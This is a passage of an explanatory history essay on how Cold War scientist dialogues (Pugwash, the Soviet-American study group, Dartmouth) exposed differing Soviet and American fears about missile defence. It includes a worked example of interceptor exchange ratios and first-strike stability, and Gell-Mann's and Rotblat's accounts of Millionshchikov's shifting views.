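# How Cold War Scientist Dialogues Brought Out Soviet and American Fears About Missile Defence

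## The scientists' dialogues and the missile-defence dispute

From 1957 until the last years of the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists and other prominent citizens met unofficially to discuss nuclear weapons, mainly through the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group and the Dartmouth Conferences. The two sides' fears differed most over missile defence, the attempt to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. The talks are part of the background to the 1972 ABM Treaty, which barred nationwide missile defences in both countries, and to the Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile-defence research programme that President Ronald Reagan announced in March 1983. It is hard to establish how much the talks influenced either.

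### Missiles, interceptors and deterrence

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns for the first few minutes of its flight and then coasts to its target on an arc. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) spends most of that arc above the atmosphere. The warhead is the part that comes down and explodes, and one missile can carry several. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system consists of radars and interceptors meant to destroy incoming missiles or warheads.

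In the 1960s neither country could stop a large attack, and both relied on deterrence, each trying to convince the other that an attack would bring ruin in return. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense, said that strategists normally used "first strike" to mean an attack that eliminates the other side's means of hitting back, though it could also mean simply shooting first. Deterrence rests on the retaliatory force, the weapons that would survive such an attack and could still reach the attacker. By McNamara's count, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground launchers, 656 missile launchers on 41 submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. Those on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and he estimated that 400 of them, if delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry.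 If every alert weapon was launched, Soviet defences of all kinds would have had to stop more than four in five to keep the damage below that level.

Some strategists came to regard missile defence as a threat because an ABM system, like a first strike, reduces the number of retaliatory warheads that reach their targets. In a draft memorandum to President Johnson, McNamara observed that the Soviets seemed to see American forces as a potential first-strike threat, just as Americans saw Soviet forces.

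### Pugwash, the study group and Dartmouth

Policy talks between people from rival states who do not represent their governments are now called Track II dialogue. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) use a version of the term in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, where they describe Pugwash as a forum for "second-track nuclear diplomacy".

Pugwash grew out of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, an appeal against nuclear war that the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out in London on 9 July 1955. Its eleven signatories, including Albert Einstein, called on scientists to "assemble in conference". Two years later, twenty-two scientists, four of them Soviet, met in the Nova Scotia village of Pugwash. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the meeting. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe an organisation that improvised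 as it grew. A Continuing Committee decided whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation. By 1967 some 430 scientists had attended at least one conference, and 223 people from forty-seven countries came to the twentieth-anniversary meeting in Munich. The organisers hoped to pass ideas discreetly to governments through political contacts, so they wanted some Western participants with ties to the establishment. These participants also helped protect Pugwash against the common Western charge that its scientists were naive or communist stooges. Boyd (2022), in the *Summer 2022 Bulletin* of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recounts how the Academy, a learned society in Cambridge, Massachusetts, steered American participation from 1961.

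Large international conferences are poorly suited to long technical arguments between two countries. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, argues that scientists who wanted to affect policy needed something smaller, and he traces the proposal for a Soviet-American study group to the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. Its leading American was Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist. Kubbig dates Doty's leadership from 1962, but *RG XXI-B*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' guide to the group's papers, lists Richard Leghorn and Donald Brennan as chairs for 1961 and 1962 and Doty only from 1963, the year the Ford Foundation began funding the group. Both dates precede the first joint meeting, which was held off the record in Cambridge over two weeks in June 1964. The agenda included anti-missile systems, international tension and the spread of nuclear weapons. Mikhail Millionshchikov,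 vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, secured his academy's cooperation. The group met irregularly after that. For some years from 1966, its members relied largely on Pugwash for contact with their Soviet counterparts, though the files also record a separate meeting in Moscow at the end of December 1967. Regular bilateral sessions resumed in October 1969, and the last took place in August 1975.

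The Moscow meeting was unofficial, but several participants had government ties. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow*, a list the research institute compiled from several sources, has seven American and ten Soviet members, besides Soviet observers. Doty and two of his colleagues were current or former members of the President's Science Advisory Committee, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, was a White House consultant. The Soviet members included Aleksandr Shchukin, a radio engineer who was also a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons production. A first deputy defence minister attended as an observer. The National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) record that the Americans prepared for the trip at a briefing with officials of the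 State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency three weeks earlier. Almost everyone in the American group thought the most useful result of the trip would be to bring the Soviets to official talks.

The first Dartmouth Conference, held at Dartmouth College in Hanover, New Hampshire, from 28 October to 4 November 1960, had a different kind of guest list. The playwright Alexandr Korneichuk led the ten Soviet delegates, who included a composer, a film director, a radiologist, an authority on international law and the general secretary of the Soviet Baptist union. Among the Americans were the former ambassador to Moscow George Kennan, the economic historian Walt Rostow and the choreographer Agnes de Mille. Arms control was one of five subjects; another was "the psychological foundations of peace". Yet the meeting was part of an exchange programme agreed between Washington and Moscow,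 and the organisers consulted the State Department on their plans, according to the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *U.S.-Soviet Amity in Hanover* (1960). The Ford Foundation paid for American participation and the costs of the meeting.

The study group was the smallest and most technical of these forums and had the closest ties to weapons policy. Pugwash had the widest international membership, and Dartmouth the broadest range of professions. Some people took part in more than one. Leghorn was in Hanover in 1960, a year before he began organising the study group. Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer who became President Kennedy's science adviser, was also there, and in 1967 he was one of the seven Americans in Moscow.

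This closeness to officials makes influence plausible but hard to prove. An idea that appeared first in a private meeting and later in government policy may have come from the meeting, or officials may already have had it. Kraft and colleagues add that many of the relevant papers remain classified. They borrow a distinction from James Voorhees, who wrote a history of the Dartmouth Conferences, between direct influence on policy and influence on the climate of opinion in which governments make it. They think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly. Kubbig goes much further, crediting Pugwash and the study group with radically changing the Soviet leadership's position on ABM systems.

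### What the two states were building

Soviet engineers began work on missile defence in the 1950s and by 1961 had a system that intercepted an intermediate-range missile, according to Podvig's *Missile defense in Russia* (2017). Work on a defence of Moscow began in 1962–63. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002) describes its layout. Radars on the edge of the country, which Western analysts called Hen House, detected incoming missiles and gave warning. A much larger radar, Dog House, tracked them at long range and managed the battle. The interceptor, Galosh, carried a nuclear warhead of several megatons, so it only had to explode near its target.

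The plan called for eight complexes of sixteen interceptors each, 128 in all. Construction slowed in 1968, and by 1969–70 only half of them were ready. Even the full number would have done little against the American force. The designers had planned for an attack by six to eight ICBMs, which was a reasonable estimate when they conceived the system in 1959 but far too low ten years later. Nuclear explosions, including those of the system's own interceptors, could also blind its radars.

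American officials in the mid-1960s did not know how far the Soviet programme would go. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), McNamara estimated for the president that there would be 96 launchers around Moscow by 1970–71, and possibly 128. A second network, known as Tallinn, troubled the intelligence agencies more. It had at least 22 launch complexes, many of them across the north-western approaches to the country. Some analysts thought it was a defence against bombers, and others thought it was a defence against missiles. McNamara concluded that the United States had to plan as if the Soviet Union would have some sort of ABM system around its major cities by the early 1970s. Tallinn turned out to be weak and rather ineffective, according to historians at the State Department's Office of the Historian, but in the meantime the Joint Chiefs of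 Staff had cited it as proof of hostile intent and as a reason to build an American system.

Soviet leaders did nothing to calm such fears. The CIA's *Soviet Statements on Strategic Defensive Missile Systems* (1967) collects what they said year by year. In 1960 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, and his defence minister both said that no means of stopping ballistic missiles existed. By October 1961 the minister was declaring the problem solved, and in July 1962 Khrushchev boasted of missiles that could hit a fly in space. The CIA's analysts warned that Soviet leaders often tailored public claims for propaganda. Private remarks are more telling. At the study group's first meeting, in June 1964, the Soviet delegates said that their government was firmly committed to an ABM system and that "the defense can catch up with the offense". In January 1967 a Soviet general, P. I. Batov, told the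 American army attaché in Moscow that the high command was unanimous in thinking a system essential. He conceded that no system gave complete protection, but said that one would make the enemy's task harder and ensure that part of the Soviet retaliatory force survived. Batov had reasons to exaggerate to a foreign attaché, but his claim was more modest than Khrushchev's.

The United States had been working on missile defence since 1955. Its first design, Nike-Zeus, used a slow interceptor that had to launch long before the incoming warhead reached the atmosphere. In space, a light decoy travels just like a warhead, so the defenders could not tell them apart. The radars turned mechanically and could track only a few objects at a time, so a mass attack would have overwhelmed them. President Eisenhower refused to put Nike-Zeus into production. Its successor, Nike-X, dates from 1961–62 and dealt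 with both problems. Its phased-array radars steered their beams electronically, so they could track many objects at once. Its very fast interceptor, Sprint, could launch after the air had slowed the decoys and separated them from the heavier warheads. In 1965 the designers added a long-range interceptor to attack above the atmosphere, which gave the system two chances at each warhead.

McNamara estimated the investment cost at $8.2 billion for a version with Sprint batteries at 25 cities and $17.6 billion for one with batteries at 50, and he warned that such estimates usually proved 50 to 100 per cent too low. He expected the cost to reach about $40 billion over ten years once the cities left out began to complain. The Joint Chiefs recommended the 25-city version, and Congress had already voted about $168 million to prepare for production. McNamara advised the president against it in December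 1966, chiefly because he expected the Soviet Union to respond with more missiles. He made the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at the Glassboro summit in June 1967. Kosygin was "bemused", according to a caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic stability during middle cold war* (2021).

Three months later McNamara partly gave way. *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1967) covers his speech of 18 September, in which he argued that a heavy American system would only provoke a Soviet build-up, but announced a light one. Gwertzman (1967) reported in *U.S. to Build Missile Defense but Still Wants Arms Controls* that the system would cost $5 billion and that its declared purpose was to stop a future Chinese attack. Soviet planners had some reason to doubt that the system was meant only for China. Before the speech, Rostow,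 by then Johnson's special assistant, had told the president in a memorandum that it would also significantly protect the Minuteman missiles against a Soviet attack. The administration named the system Sentinel (LBJ Presidential Library, 2025).

### A fear that changed sides

In the 1960s, most of those who argued that missile defence was dangerous were American. According to Physics Today, American scientists told their Soviet counterparts in 1964 that ABM systems would fail against a determined adversary and set off a race between offence and defence, and proposed a treaty to limit such systems. Most of the Soviet listeners saw missile defence as plain self-protection. Twenty years later the positions had reversed, with an American president promoting a shield and Soviet officials trying to stop it. Podvig's study of the Soviet response to SDI counts missile defence and the militarisation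 of space among the most contentious issues in the arms negotiations of the 1980s.

One explanation is that the Soviets had learned the argument, in part from the Americans they met, and held to it when Washington dropped it. A less flattering one is that each side worried about missile defences it did not have itself. Neither explanation fits everyone. The Joint Chiefs wanted an American ABM system in 1966, while the Secretary of Defense was arguing against it. Soviet laboratories kept exploring lasers and space-based defences in the 1970s and increased that work in response to SDI. Assessing what the dialogues achieved therefore requires identifying whose views changed and when.

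| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1957 | Twenty-two scientists hold the first Pugwash conference in Nova Scotia |
| October–November 1960 | The first Dartmouth Conference meets; the same year, participants at Pugwash's Moscow conference discuss a bilateral study group |
| 1962–63 | The Soviet Union begins building an ABM system around Moscow |
| June 1964 | The study group holds its first joint meeting, in Cambridge, Massachusetts |
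| June 1967 | McNamara argues against missile defence to Kosygin at Glassboro |
| September 1967 | McNamara announces the light ABM system later named Sentinel |
| December 1967 | American and Soviet scientists discuss strategic weapons privately in Moscow |
| 1972 | The two governments sign the ABM Treaty |
| August 1975 | The study group meets for the last time |
| March 1983 | Reagan announces SDI |
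| 1987 | The two governments sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty |

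## Why a missile shield can look like preparation for a first strike

American critics of missile defence in the 1960s thought it would upset arms-race stability, a condition in which neither side has reason to answer the other's deployments by building more weapons. They also thought it would upset crisis stability, in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Some American officials accepted the argument about the arms race but rejected the one about crises.

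### How a defence can produce more warheads

A government whose enemy builds interceptors can accept a weaker deterrent, or restore it by adding missiles, putting more warheads on each one or using decoys. If it restores the deterrent, the country with the interceptors has spent a great deal of money and is as exposed as before. That country may then buy more interceptors, and the cycle begins again. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) quotes Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, telling members of Congress in June 1972 that a limit on ABM systems "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems".

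Weapons take years to build, so planners respond to the defences they expect as well as those they can see. In the U.S. Department of Defense memorandum of December 1966, McNamara described how the Pentagon had sped up work on the Poseidon submarine missile and planned a new Minuteman with three separately aimed warheads, as a hedge against a full Soviet ABM system and multiple warheads on large Soviet missiles. Under the approved programme, the number of American ballistic missiles would hardly change between 1967 and 1976, but the number of warheads on them would rise from 1,566 to 6,931. The Soviet Union never built a nationwide defence, and McNamara, in *Long Road to Reykjavik*, later conceded that Washington had perhaps been wrong to expect one.

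How expensive this race is for each side depends on the exchange ratio, which is what the defender must spend, in interceptors or money, to cancel one added attacking warhead. Suppose the defender fires *n* interceptors at each warhead, and each has an independent probability *p* of destroying it. All of them miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the attack is large enough to use up the interceptors, then:

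Exchange ratio in interceptors = *n* ÷ [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Exchange ratio in money = exchange ratio in interceptors × (price of an interceptor ÷ price of a warhead)

The price of an interceptor should include its share of the radars, and the price of a warhead its share of the missile and launcher. If the ratio of defence cost to offence cost is above 1, the attacker can cancel the defence for less than it cost, while below 1 the defender can counter added warheads for less than the attacker spent on them.

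McNamara estimated how much the Soviet Union would have to spend to offset American spending on missile defence, assuming it responded with ICBMs on mobile launchers. His figures varied with the number of American deaths that Soviet leaders thought they had to be able to threaten. If they thought 22 million enough, one Soviet dollar would offset four American dollars. At 44 million the costs were equal, and at 66 million the Soviet Union would have to spend about $1.67 for every American dollar. Even on the Pentagon's own figures, offence was not always cheaper than defence. McNamara put more weight on what he called "the virtual certainty that the Soviets will act to maintain their deterrent". He added that they could respond much more cheaply by putting multiple warheads and decoys on their large SS-9 missiles.

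### Why a shield works best after a first strike

A full attack can overwhelm a missile defence by sending more warheads than it has interceptors. But if the country with the defence strikes first, its interceptors face only the enemy warheads that survive. A shield that would be nearly useless to a country waiting for an attack might therefore be very useful to one that attacked first.

A shield can create pressure to strike first even if neither government wants a war. In a severe crisis, the side without a shield may fear that an attack would destroy many of its missiles on the ground and that the shield would stop the rest. That gives it a reason to launch early. The side with the shield can foresee this, so it has a reason to launch even earlier.

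American planners feared that the Soviet Union would combine an extensive, effective ABM system with missiles accurate enough to destroy large numbers of Minutemen in their silos. McNamara's memorandum described this as the most severe threat to the American deterrent. He told Johnson that the Soviet Union would base its response to an American ABM system on the possibility of a war in which the United States struck first and the Soviet Union retaliated. He estimated that such a retaliation in 1976 would kill about 80 million Americans if the country had no ABM system, 15 million if it had a light one and 5 million if it had a heavy one, provided the Soviet Union had not added weapons in response. A Soviet planner who saw similar figures would have concluded that his country was about to lose most of its deterrent.

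### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, two countries have 1,000 warheads each. One also has 300 interceptors and fires two at each incoming warhead. Each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of success, independently of the other, so 9 per cent of the engaged warheads (0.3 × 0.3) get past both.

If the other country attacks with all 1,000 of its warheads, the interceptors can engage only 150. They stop about 137, and about 863 arrive. If the country with the shield strikes first and leaves its opponent with 100 warheads, the interceptors can engage all of them, and about 9 arrive. The shield therefore stops about 14 per cent of a full attack but 91 per cent of a weakened retaliation. The country would also have 100 interceptors left over, and if it used them to fire three at each warhead instead of two, fewer than 3 warheads would arrive.

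The exchange ratio here is 2 ÷ 0.91, or about 2.2 interceptors for each warhead. The opponent can therefore cancel the shield's effect on a full attack by adding about 137 warheads, so that 1,000 would again arrive. At $10 million per warhead, this would cost about $1.37 billion. The 300 interceptors cost more than that unless each one costs less than about $4.5 million, a little under half the price of a warhead. Below that price, the defender can match each addition for less than the opponent spends on it.

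Restoring the opponent's ability to retaliate is harder. If a first strike still destroys nine warheads in ten, only about 14 of the 137 new ones survive, and the number that get through the shield rises from 9 to about 10. To deliver 100 warheads after a first strike, as it could before the shield existed, the opponent needs about 137 more warheads that survive the strike. It could put that many on submarines or mobile launchers that the attacker cannot find. If it kept to vulnerable launchers, it would need about 1,365 more, and the interceptors would be worth buying even at ten times the earlier price. This may be why McNamara based his estimate of the cost of the Soviet response on mobile missiles.

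The result also depends on how well the interceptors perform and whether the radars can tell real warheads from decoys. In the table, only one assumption changes at a time. A "perfect" decoy is one the radars cannot distinguish from a warhead.

| Assumption | Warheads that arrive from a full attack by 1,000 | Warheads that arrive from a retaliation by 100 | Interceptors per warhead stopped in a full attack |
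|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 1,000 | 100 | – |
| Original example | 863 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Each interceptor succeeds with probability 0.9 | 851 | 1 | 2.0 |
| One perfect decoy with each warhead | 932 | 32 | 4.4 |
| Nine perfect decoys with each warhead | 986 | 86 | 22 |

Better interceptors hardly help against the full attack, because the shield still runs out of them, but they let it stop almost all of the retaliation. Decoys help the retaliation get through. With one decoy per warhead, the 100 surviving warheads become 200 objects. The shield can engage 150 of these, of which 75 on average are warheads, and it stops about 68 of those. With nine decoys per warhead, the shield is of little use even after a first strike. McNamara warned in his memorandum that telling warheads from decoys would "always remain an unresolved issue", however many tests the Army ran. But a planner on the other side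 would have to allow for the possibility that his decoys would fail.

### Would anyone be tempted?

In the example, a shield helps a country that strikes first, but it does not necessarily give the country more reason to do so. Without the shield, the country can expect 1,000 warheads if it waits to be attacked and 100 if it strikes first, a difference of 900. With the shield, it can expect 863 and 9, a difference of 854. Measured in warheads, the shield slightly reduces the advantage of striking first.

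The argument about crises therefore depends on how damage grows with the number of warheads. Most of a country's cities would be gone long before the 863rd warhead, so the shield does almost nothing for a country that waits. For a country that strikes first, facing 9 warheads instead of 100 might mean a catastrophe it could survive rather than its end. If leaders see it that way, the shield is valuable only to a side that strikes first, which is why critics thought it could tempt a country to do so.

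In McNamara's own estimates, a missile shield reduced the number of American lives saved by striking first. For a war in 1976 with no American ABM system, he estimated about 100 million American deaths if the Soviet Union struck first and 80 million if the United States did, a difference of 20 million. With the light system, 15 million Americans would die in either case, so striking first saved nobody. With the heavy system, it saved 5 million. The saving was also under 20 million in the cases where the Soviet Union had responded with mobile missiles. McNamara warned that small changes in the forces or the pattern of attack could shift these results considerably. They also depend on interceptors working well even against a full attack, and a shield that good protects its owner whoever starts the war. The temptation to strike first should be strongest with a mediocre shield, which could stop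 a weak retaliation but not a full attack.

Cleveland (1967), the American ambassador to NATO, gave the allies a similar assessment that March in *Statement by Ambassador Cleveland at Special Meeting of the Council*. He accepted the argument about the arms race almost entirely. He was virtually certain that the Soviet Union would react to an American system, and he expected the result to be a costlier and perhaps more dangerous stalemate. But he did not think that ABM systems on both sides would tempt either to strike first. He conceded that a first strike combined with a defence would reduce casualties more than either could alone, but the attacker could not be confident of avoiding heavy losses in any of the Pentagon's calculations. He also thought that uncertainty about how the new weapons would perform was more likely to make leaders cautious than reckless.

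In a memorandum to Nixon in May 1969, which Burr summarises, Kissinger advised that a ban on ABM systems was probably not in the American interest, because it would improve the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate after an American first strike. He thought the size of that retaliation would probably affect a president's resolve in a crisis. Kissinger was not recommending a first strike, but he thought a weaker Soviet retaliatory force would give an American president more freedom in a confrontation, which was close to what a Soviet planner would have feared.

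### The case for defending one's own people

The simplest argument for missile defence is that a government has a duty to protect its people if it can. An October 1967 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1967) listed the overwhelming American offensive forces and observed that the country had virtually no defences. McNamara knew how a decision against deployment would sound to voters. He told Johnson that it "on the surface appears to place dollars before lives".

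McNamara's figures make the objection stronger than he allowed. He wrote that an ABM system would not reduce the damage from a Soviet attack "in any meaningful sense" once the Soviet Union had responded. Yet he estimated that a Soviet first strike would kill 100 million Americans with no system, and 75 million with the heavy system if the Soviet Union responded with 650 new mobile missiles. If it chose multiple warheads instead, the estimate was about 60 million. Someone who thinks deterrence might fail could reasonably consider saving 25 to 40 million lives worth the money. McNamara answered that the system would not make an attack less likely, and that preventing one had to come first.

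Major General Nikolai Talensky of the Soviet General Staff defended anti-missile weapons in "Anti-Missile Systems and Disarmament", published in the Moscow journal *International Affairs* in October 1964. He argued that such a weapon threatens nobody who does not attack, because it goes into action only after the other side has launched. He thought a state that could defend itself relied mainly on its own strength, while one that depended on mutual deterrence alone also relied on its adversary's goodwill. He believed deterrence and defence reinforced each other, and rejected the claim that combining them was unstable. Millionshchikov gave the American scientists a similar answer at a Pugwash meeting in India. Kosygin agreed, telling reporters in London in February 1967 that defensive systems did not cause arms races and helped to prevent the annihilation of people.

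Talensky had considered retaliation in an earlier article, which Time reported while Khrushchev was in power. He wrote that there was "no practical way to repulse a nuclear rocket attack" and that a country hit by surprise could still strike back. By 1964 he apparently thought the technology had improved. Cleveland told the NATO allies that Soviet officials and scholars had heard the Western argument at Pugwash and elsewhere, and had understood it "well enough to publish rebuttals".

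Soviet officers also had a less reassuring reason to want a defence. In *The Fundamentals of Antimissile Defense*, Podgornyy (1962), a colonel-general of aviation, called reliable antimissile defence one of the most important conditions for "the successful conduct of a modern war". He was writing for a restricted military journal that the CIA obtained and translated. The article drew on foreign sources, so it is weak evidence of Soviet war plans. Still, an American who read it alongside Talensky could have wondered whether the shield was for surviving an attack or for fighting a war.

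A thin defence is easier to justify because it is not designed to stop a full attack. It could destroy a missile launched by accident, or protect a country from an enemy with few weapons. McNamara's memorandum described a system against China with about 900 interceptors at an investment cost of $3.3 billion. He estimated that a Chinese attack with 25 missiles would kill 4 per cent of Americans without the system and almost none with it. In an attack with 100 missiles, the system would reduce deaths from 10 per cent to between 2 and 6 per cent. He did not think the United States needed to decide yet, because it could build the defence faster than China could build the missiles.

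Some American critics reject the stability argument altogether. Trachtenberg (2026), in *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control*, calls the idea that missile defences are destabilising a dated Cold War notion, and he supports President Trump's Golden Dome programme for defending the American homeland. He objects to mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither side will attack as long as each can destroy the other's society, and finds it odd that people once thought it morally superior to keep nuclear war as destructive as possible. He also argues that American targeting policy has moved away from cities since the 1970s. This is a serious point about what deterrence should threaten, but it does not remove the concern about a first strike, because a shield that can stop most of a weakened retaliation can do so whether the warheads are aimed at cities or at air bases.

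Paul Doty, who led the American side of the study group, described mutual deterrence in 1967 as an "unpleasant code by which to live", but one that had worked, according to the National Security Archive. People's views of deterrence could also follow their views of missile defence. Wildavsky (1969), in *The Politics of ABM*, noticed that supporters of the American system, who had mostly believed in deterrence, were now challenging it, while opponents who had once been sceptical of deterrence had become attached to it.

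### The premises in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how many warheads are enough to deter. If the prospect of losing nine cities would stop any leader, the shield in the example would not tempt anyone to strike first. The other side's deterrent would still work after a first strike, so it would not need to build more warheads. If deterrence takes hundreds of warheads, the shield is dangerous in a crisis and the other side has to respond. Cleveland's position, that the Soviet Union would certainly react and that neither side would be tempted, makes sense only if governments demand a larger deterrent for themselves than they think is needed to restrain the enemy. That is plausible, because planners would rather waste money on too many warheads than risk their country by having too few.

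The less a missile shield can do against a full attack, the more an adversary will wonder what else it is for. Talensky's argument is strongest for a defence that can stop a full attack, since its owner has little to gain from striking first. Rathjens and Kaysen compared Johnson's decision to deploy with President George W. Bush's more than three decades later, and saw no near-term prospect of defending the population in either case. In *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984) reached a similar conclusion about Reagan's programme and expected it to set off a major expansion of the arms race.

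It is also hard to tell from outside what a defence is for. In the worked example, the interceptors work the same way whether 100 incoming warheads are the whole arsenal of a small country or the remains of a large one. An adversary can learn more from where a government puts its interceptors. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann, who studied the problem for the American government in the summers of 1962 and 1963, considered defending a missile base stabilising and defending a big city destabilising. Interceptors around missile silos preserve a country's ability to retaliate and leave its cities exposed, so they make a first strike less attractive to either side. A thin defence of the whole country is harder to interpret, because its radars and interceptors could form the base of a larger system. McNamara himself expected any American system to grow once construction began.

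## How American scientists presented the case against missile defence, 1964 to 1966

In January 1964, at the twelfth Pugwash conference in Udaipur, north-western India, three Americans presented a paper on the dangers of deploying ABM systems around large cities. One was the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. In *Meeting Millionshchikov*, a conversation recorded in October 1997, he names the others as Carl Kaysen, who had just stepped down as deputy to the president's national security adviser, and Jack Ruina, who was or had recently been head of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency.

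According to Pugwash's April newsletter (1964), 56 participants and 10 observers from 25 countries met from 27 January to 1 February in the Lake Palace Hotel, a former maharana's palace on an island in a lake, where they all stayed. The authors showed their paper to the Soviet delegation before circulating it more widely, which Gell-Mann says they did "out of courtesy". This also gave the Soviets a night to read the paper and let their leader reply over breakfast instead of in front of the whole conference.

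### The American argument

In another of the 1997 recordings, Gell-Mann argues that city defences could never seriously protect a population and would harm both arms-race stability and crisis stability. He says his earlier report for the American government was so highly classified that very few people read it. The Pugwash paper presented the argument to a Soviet delegation when few American officials had seen it in his report.

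The day before Thanksgiving in 1961, Ruina had explained to President Kennedy what Nike-Zeus could and could not do. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jack Ruina, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), he compared missile defence with the Battle of Britain, when the defenders shot down roughly a tenth of the German bombers on each raid. That was enough, because the ninety in every hundred that got through could do only limited damage with ordinary explosives, and each aircraft survived only ten or so raids. Against hydrogen bombs, stopping fifty bombers out of a hundred would not be enough, because one bomb could destroy a city. Missiles were even harder to defend against, because a good decoy weighed only a pound or two. An attacker who gave up 200 pounds of payload could add a hundred or more false targets, and the defender's computers would have only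 minutes to sort them from the warheads.

In two interviews that Spencer (1994) published as *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*, Joseph Rotblat, the secretary-general of Pugwash, stressed that an attacker could saturate a defence cheaply.

Soviet delegates could have had political reasons to distrust the paper. That same month, at the disarmament conference in Geneva, the American government had proposed a verified freeze on strategic nuclear weapons that would include anti-missile missiles. In the July newsletter of Pugwash (1964), the science writer John Maddox called the Soviet response lukewarm and found this unsurprising, since a freeze would preserve what seemed to be an American lead. The paper's argument resembled part of this proposal, and two of the paper's authors had recently held government posts. Suspicion would have been natural, though Gell-Mann does not recall anyone voicing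 it.

### Breakfast at Udaipur

When the two groups met the next morning, nobody spoke until they had finished their coffee. Then Mikhail Millionshchikov, the physicist who led the Soviet delegation, quoted Niels Bohr's remark that in the present state of physics a theory had to be crazy to be correct. He said the American paper easily met this requirement because it was "completely crazy".

Millionshchikov went on to say that people in Moscow recognised him from his photographs and asked what Soviet scientists could do to protect them from American missiles. He told them not to worry, because Soviet science could accomplish anything and would build a system that let them sleep quietly. Now the Americans were using exchange-ratio arguments from the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the U.S. Air Force, to suggest that the Soviet Union should not defend itself. If his government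 adopted that policy, he said, it "would not receive a single vote at the next election". Soviet ballots offered only one candidate, and the Americans tried not to laugh too loudly.

As Gell-Mann tells it, Millionshchikov could not accept that a government should deliberately leave its people exposed to missiles if it had some hope of stopping them. By this account, he did not dispute the American calculations, or claim that his side could tell decoys from warheads or that interceptors were cheap. Rotblat remembered the Soviet position similarly, as almost a simple moral demand to defend their own people. Soviet engineers had by then begun work on a defence of Moscow, so Millionshchikov was also defending a project his government had already chosen.

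The speech was partly a performance. Millionshchikov was talking in front of his own delegation, and a physicist of his standing is unlikely to have believed that nothing was beyond Soviet science. But the fear he described also existed on the American side. Ruina recalled American supporters of missile defence asking whether saving ten or twenty million lives was not worth some twenty billion dollars. He thought the calculations behind the question were probably meaningless, but he found the argument hard to counter.

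The conference's public statement did not mention missile defence, but it supported a minimum deterrent, a small nuclear force that each of the two powers would keep while they disarmed. It also welcomed a Soviet proposal to keep these forces until disarmament was complete. This position was hard to reconcile with what Millionshchikov had said at breakfast, since even a modest ABM system might stop such a small force.

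### The message at Dubna

Gell-Mann saw Millionshchikov again that summer at an international physics conference in Dubna, a Soviet research centre north of Moscow. In the recording, which Web of Stories published, Gell-Mann says that Millionshchikov went from table to table in the cafeteria, then sat down with him and asked whether he remembered the meeting in India, the paper and what Millionshchikov had said about it. Gell-Mann said he would never forget it. Millionshchikov replied, "Well, it's not so crazy," and left.

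Millionshchikov had no particular role at the conference, and particle physics was not his field. Gell-Mann concluded that Millionshchikov had come to Dubna only to deliver the message, and that somebody had got the argument into the Soviet establishment.

Between the two encounters, Millionshchikov had met both of Gell-Mann's co-authors again. He led the Soviet team at the study group's first meeting, held from 8 to 19 June 1964 at a country house in Dedham, Massachusetts, and then at Harvard. Pugwash's July newsletter lists Kaysen as a full participant and Ruina as attending part of the meeting, but does not list Gell-Mann. It describes the talks as an intensive examination of mainly technological problems. Afterwards, Millionshchikov and his American co-chairman, Paul Doty, said that the two sides understood each other much better on a number of issues. If Millionshchikov did change his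 mind that year, these twelve days of talks are a more likely cause than the paper and the tense breakfast.

But at the June meeting the Soviet delegates were still defending their government's commitment to an ABM system. Talensky, who was on Millionshchikov's team, published his defence of anti-missile weapons that October. So even if the Soviet establishment had heard the American argument by the summer, it had not accepted it. "Not so crazy" was a small concession in any case. Millionshchikov may have meant that he now agreed, that colleagues in Moscow had taken the idea seriously, or only that the Americans should keep talking to him. Gell-Mann mentions nobody else at the table, so the story depends on his account alone.

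### Venice, and when Millionshchikov changed his mind

Rotblat placed the change later. He told Spencer that in India the Americans did not think they had convinced Millionshchikov, who listened and explained why his own view was right. They resumed the discussion in Venice the following year. Rotblat believed that by then Millionshchikov had discussed the matter with the government and the generals, who wanted more detail on how missile defence would affect the arms race. In Venice he pressed the Soviet objections to get answers he could use at home. "In Russia he took our position," Rotblat said. "In our meeting, he took their position!" In Rotblat's account, Millionshchikov fully accepted the American argument a little later.

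The Venice conference met from 11 to 16 April 1965 on the island of San Giorgio Maggiore, with 77 participants from 20 countries. The newsletter that Pugwash (1965) issued that month lists Millionshchikov, Talensky and Rotblat among the participants, but none of the three Americans who, according to Gell-Mann, wrote the paper. The conference's statement covers bombers, foreign bases, nuclear tests, biological weapons and the war in Vietnam, but not missile defence. In July, Pugwash (1965) printed abstracts of most of the conference papers, and none of those papers is on missile defence. The closest is a proposal by the British politician Philip Noel-Baker for small expert groups on several subjects, including the value of anti-missile missiles.

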